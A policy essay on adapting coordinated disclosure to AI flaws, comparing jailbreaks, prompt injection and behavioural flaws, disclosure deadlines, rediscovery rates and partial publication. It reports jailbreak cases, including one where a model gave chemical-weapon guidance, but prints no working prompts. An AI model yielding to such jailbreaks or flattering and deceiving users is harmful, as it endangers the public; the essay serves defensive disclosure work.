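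Shared ownership of a flaw is less of a problem when each owner can make a clear repair. For example, researchers found a way to recover reasoning that several providers' models were meant to hide. Willison writes that all the providers acknowledged the report and that the same attacks then stopped working.

### Fixes that exist and reach users

Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong approach to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried the feedback tools that Google offers instead. Users can label an answer as unsafe with the thumbs-down button, but they get no acknowledgement and have nowhere to describe the jailbreak method.

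Developers can often block a known family of jailbreaks quickly, but they can't guarantee that no variant will get through. A disclosure deadline can therefore reasonably require a developer to stop the reported technique and its obvious variants, but not to make the model impossible to jailbreak.

Even the smaller task may be hard to verify. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (December 2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who had worked with CERT staff at Carnegie Mellon. The researcher had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked these as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher retried one of them, called Inception, and said exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also said Anthropic did not answer emails about it.

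This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether the fix never worked or a later update undid it. "Resolved" could also mean that Anthropic decided the answers were not dangerous enough to block.

Hosted models meet the fourth condition better than most software, since a repair reaches every user of the service at once. Whether open-weight models meet it depends on who the attacker is. In a prompt injection, the person running the model is the victim and wants the fix. A hospital that learns of such an attack can install a safer version or limit what its assistant may do, much as it would patch any other program. But in a jailbreak, the attacker is the one running the model and can keep the old version.

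### Who gains from publication

When a software vulnerability becomes public, defenders learn which patch to install and what signs of an attack to look for. Customers of a hosted AI model have no patch to install, but they can switch to another model, add their own filter or give an agent fewer permissions. Other developers can test their own models for the same weakness. A general description of the flaw is enough for much of this. Publishing the exact prompt lets researchers confirm the finding, but it also gives many attackers everything they need.

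Some people post jailbreaks publicly to gain attention, retaliate against a company or force a quick fix. The best argument for doing so is Schneier's 2001 argument about software, that vendors act when publicity would hurt them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour an embargo, but their experience gives this argument some support. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

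Openly publishing a jailbreak does little harm if the answer it unlocks is mildly offensive or easy to find elsewhere. The case for publishing is much weaker for chemical weapons, where a working prompt could help someone before the developer reacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Given these reports, it is hard to argue that nobody dangerous would use a published jailbreak.

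The trade-offs of disclosure are different when harmful behaviour needs no attacker. If a chatbot flatters users or handles mental-health conversations badly, people can protect themselves only if they know about it. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, decides whether to give a developer advance notice of such a flaw partly by considering whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products without helping malicious actors much.

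The five conditions therefore hold to different degrees for different kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Distinct? | One owner? | Fix exists? | Fix reaches users? | Publication helps defenders more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code around a hosted model | Yes | Usually | Yes | At once | Yes, after the fix |
| Extraction through an API feature | Yes | Each provider owns its own API | Usually, if the provider limits the feature | At once | Yes, after the fix |
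| Prompt injection of an agent | Partly | The app maker and model developer may share it | Limits on the agent reduce the harm | At once if hosted | Usually, since users can restrict the agent |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Partly | Often several developers | For known variants | At once | A general description does, a working prompt often doesn't |
| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Partly | Anyone may hold a copy | Only for new copies | Attackers can refuse it | A general warning does, a working prompt often doesn't |
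| Harmful behaviour without an attacker | Often not | Sometimes | Sometimes | At once if hosted | Usually |

### Proposals to adapt or widen the rules

Longpre and colleagues would keep the main parts of coordinated disclosure, such as standard reports and a delay before publication, and add a centre for flaws that many models share. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, which explores how far cybersecurity methods can help protect AI safeguards. Bypasses here are ways around a safeguard, including jailbreaks.

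The two agencies suggested principles for "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" and "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes", Professional Security reported. They started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software disclosure and drew on AISI's experience of judging a large public contest in which people attacked AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's new bounties could help in the same way that disclosure makes ordinary software more secure. The comparison is convincing for finding weaknesses but less so for repairing them, because a jailbreak often has no complete fix.

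Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to restore software disclosure rules that some AI bounties have dropped. Software researchers traditionally kept a finding secret for a few months and could still warn other affected companies privately. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for biological jailbreaks instead use non-disclosure agreements with no stated end. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let these agreements keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers earlier. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to notify every affected developer at the same time and publish how long each took to fix its models.

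This proposal seems the most practical for dangerous jailbreaks. It keeps the working prompt away from attackers but lets the public see whether a developer acted. It would still need developers' cooperation, because a researcher who signs a company's agreement has to follow its terms.

A wider proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, would cover all flaws in AI models, defined as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The CVE programme's narrower definition of a vulnerability leaves out, for example, a model that gives biased advice while its servers run normally.

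The broader definition would give people who find bias or dangerous advice somewhere to report it. But it works only if developers define precisely what each model is meant to do. A wrong diagnosis is clearly outside the intended behaviour of a model that sorts X-rays, but a developer that describes its chatbot only as a general assistant can dispute almost any report. A wider process would also need a way to separate urgent attacks from what could be millions of ordinary mistakes.

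CNAS wants the US government to run the disclosure process for jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would rate the severity, share information within the government and "authorize public disclosure". They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

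A government centre could press developers who ignore researchers to respond, and it could test many models before issuing a warning. Giving it control over publication is riskier. Coordinated disclosure worked for software partly because researchers could publish without anyone's permission. If officials wanted to protect a company or keep a technique for their own use, they might delay publication long after the flaw was fixed. A set limit on that delay would reduce the risk.

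### How rediscovery affects a deadline

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw. Suppose other people find it independently at an average rate of λ times a month. The chance that nobody has found it after t months is e^(−λt), so the chance that somebody has is 1 − e^(−λt). At an illustrative rate of 0.3 a month, the chance is about 59% after three months.

Published estimates for software are much lower. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private stockpile of secret exploits and estimated that outsiders had publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities after a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that people discovered 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities in their data independently at least twice within a year. Converted to monthly rates, these figures give the following chances:

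| Basis | Rate per month | Within 1 month | Within 2 months | Within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.005 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 20% a year | 0.019 | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Illustrative rate | 0.3 | 26% | 45% | 59% |

The two estimates measure different things. Vulnerabilities in a secret stockpile may be unusually hard to find, and an attacker who finds one may never disclose it. Both estimates also date from before AI models could search large amounts of code. In November 2026, MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had found an 18-year-old flaw in widely used server firmware, and that Google had found it too. One case can't establish a new rate, but it suggests that the earlier estimates may now be too low. Fixes for that flaw may take months, which gives other people more time to find it.

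The evidence on AI models also consists of individual cases. A second team independently found the API weakness that exposed the size of the hidden dimensions in OpenAI's models, and several people noticed ChatGPT's strange behaviour before the researchers who extracted its training data published their work. In September 2025, a researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety, turned a tool for creating training data into a universal jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator independently developed a jailbreak with a similar pretext.

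These cases show that rediscovery happens, but not how often, because people are more likely to write about a flaw that two teams found than about one that nobody else noticed. Developers could better estimate the rediscovery rate by counting duplicate reports. If 13 of 50 reported jailbreaks were independently reported again within a month, the rate would be −ln(37/50), or about 0.3 a month. This would be a minimum, because attackers don't report what they find.

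An attacker may not need a jailbreak that has been kept secret if another one achieves the same result. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a method in February 2026 that improves attacks using only a model's responses. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If an expert team can find a new jailbreak in a day, keeping one secret offers little protection from similar experts. Secrecy still protects against the much larger number of people who could copy a jailbreak prompt but couldn't write one themselves.

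Frequent rediscovery is a reason to fix flaws quickly. Suppose a developer takes two months to fix a jailbreak when it faces a deadline and six months when it doesn't. At 0.3 rediscoveries a month, the chance that someone else finds the jailbreak before the fix is 45% with the deadline and 83% without it. The deadline still helps if only one in ten of those people would misuse the jailbreak, since the chance that one of them finds it before the fix is then about 6% with the deadline and 16% without it.

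Frequent rediscovery is a much weaker reason to publish a working prompt when no fix exists. On day 90, there would be a 59% chance that somebody else had found the jailbreak, but publishing it would give it to everyone without leading to a fix. When the deadline for such a flaw passes, a public warning should therefore be issued without the prompt, so that customers can take precautions and the developer still feels some pressure.

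### Deadlines that organisations use

Transluce tries to make this distinction in advance by dividing its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Its August 2026 policy is meant to meet AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations of AI. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

Under Transluce's policy, a security vulnerability must be reproducible, be widely recognised as undesirable, give malicious actors meaningful help in causing harm in the near term, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first. For publicly available products, it waits at most 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If other companies' models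 may have the same vulnerability, Transluce may tell those companies too.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as manipulation, deception, hate speech and flattery. It considers whether a fix is possible and whether the developer is likely to make one in time. It also classes most weaknesses in safeguards as behavioural flaws. Only the most severe and widely agreed ones, such as universal jailbreaks or those that help with biological or cyber attacks, count as security vulnerabilities.

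This is a sensible compromise, but Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability is inconsistent about the worst jailbreaks. The policy gives universal jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability, yet a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix fails one of the definition's tests. A strict 60-day limit could also be dangerous in that case, so an exception lets Transluce withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the affected model.

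Another exception lets Transluce give no notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, but it may harm their users if a flaw becomes public before it is fixed. Transluce may also sign a non-disclosure agreement to get deeper access, and that agreement can override its usual rules. This makes a public deadline least certain for the tests with the deepest access.

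OpenAI sets no publication deadline for vulnerabilities that it finds in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes after the vendor explicitly consents. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the vulnerability, the vendor can't be reached or seems unlikely to act, or the public interest requires it. OpenAI may also inform coordinators and government agencies.

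OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI leaves disclosure timing open because it expects AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. Anthropic has responded to the same development by shortening its limits to 30 or 45 days, starting in January 2027. OpenAI's approach is easier on volunteer maintainers who suddenly receive many reports, while Anthropic's gives more weight to the danger that someone else will find the bug. A short initial deadline, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress, would address both concerns.

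OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish than it gives the people who test its models for biological dangers. If a software vendor ignores a vulnerability report from OpenAI, OpenAI can publish the vulnerability. Participants in its biological bounty have no similar right, because their non-disclosure agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Part of the difference is justified, since a transcript of a successful biological jailbreak could be dangerous. That danger doesn't explain why participants can't say in general terms that they found a jailbreak and how long OpenAI took to fix it.

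### Publishing part of a finding

Researchers can publish their findings but leave out the most dangerous details. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five forbidden tasks, but named the kinds of pretext that worked. Schwarz gave prompts only in abstracted form, together with the scoring rules. The MATS researcher published results for 23 models and listed the general techniques in the jailbreak, but put the full details in a private report, available on request to AI developers and government safety institutes.

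Leaving out part of a method protects less if readers can easily fill it in. The MATS researcher's techniques had all appeared in earlier publications, but readers learned from the description that a combination of them worked, and on which models. An attacker who knows this has far fewer possibilities to try. Publishing only the results and giving the techniques to vetted readers would be safer, though fewer people could check the work.

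Vetting readers also gives someone the power to decide who can check a repair. If only the developer receives the prompts, nobody independent can tell whether the repair works. Government institutes can check, but a graduate student without connections may be unable to get the prompts. An independent organisation could hold the prompts and repeat the test for anyone with a good reason, without giving them copies.

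Withholding some prompts, even from the developer, also lets Transluce test whether a repair fixes the wider flaw. Suppose Transluce has 100 prompts that use one technique and all work on a model, and it sends 50 to the developer. If none of those 50 work after the repair but 40 of the others do, the developer has mostly blocked particular prompts and left the wider flaw open. If Transluce had sent all 100, the repair might have looked complete. The developer loses some useful training examples this way, so Transluce still aims to provide specific and representative ones.

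When a finder withholds all details of a vulnerability, outsiders have no way to check the claim. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator decided not to release a jailbreak that Pliny claimed was universal. That kept a possibly dangerous prompt from people who would copy it, but left the public unable to judge the claim. An independent tester could have run the jailbreak on a fixed set of requests and published the success rate without the prompt.

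Partial publication also changes the threat behind disclosure deadlines. A responsible researcher is unlikely to publish a working chemical-weapons jailbreak when a 90-day deadline expires, and the developer knows it. The researcher can more credibly threaten to name the developer, state what kind of harm the jailbreak allows and report how long the company has left it unfixed. Google Project Zero already issues similar notices about software flaws. Such a notice could embarrass an AI developer that advertises the strength of its safeguards enough to speed up a fix.
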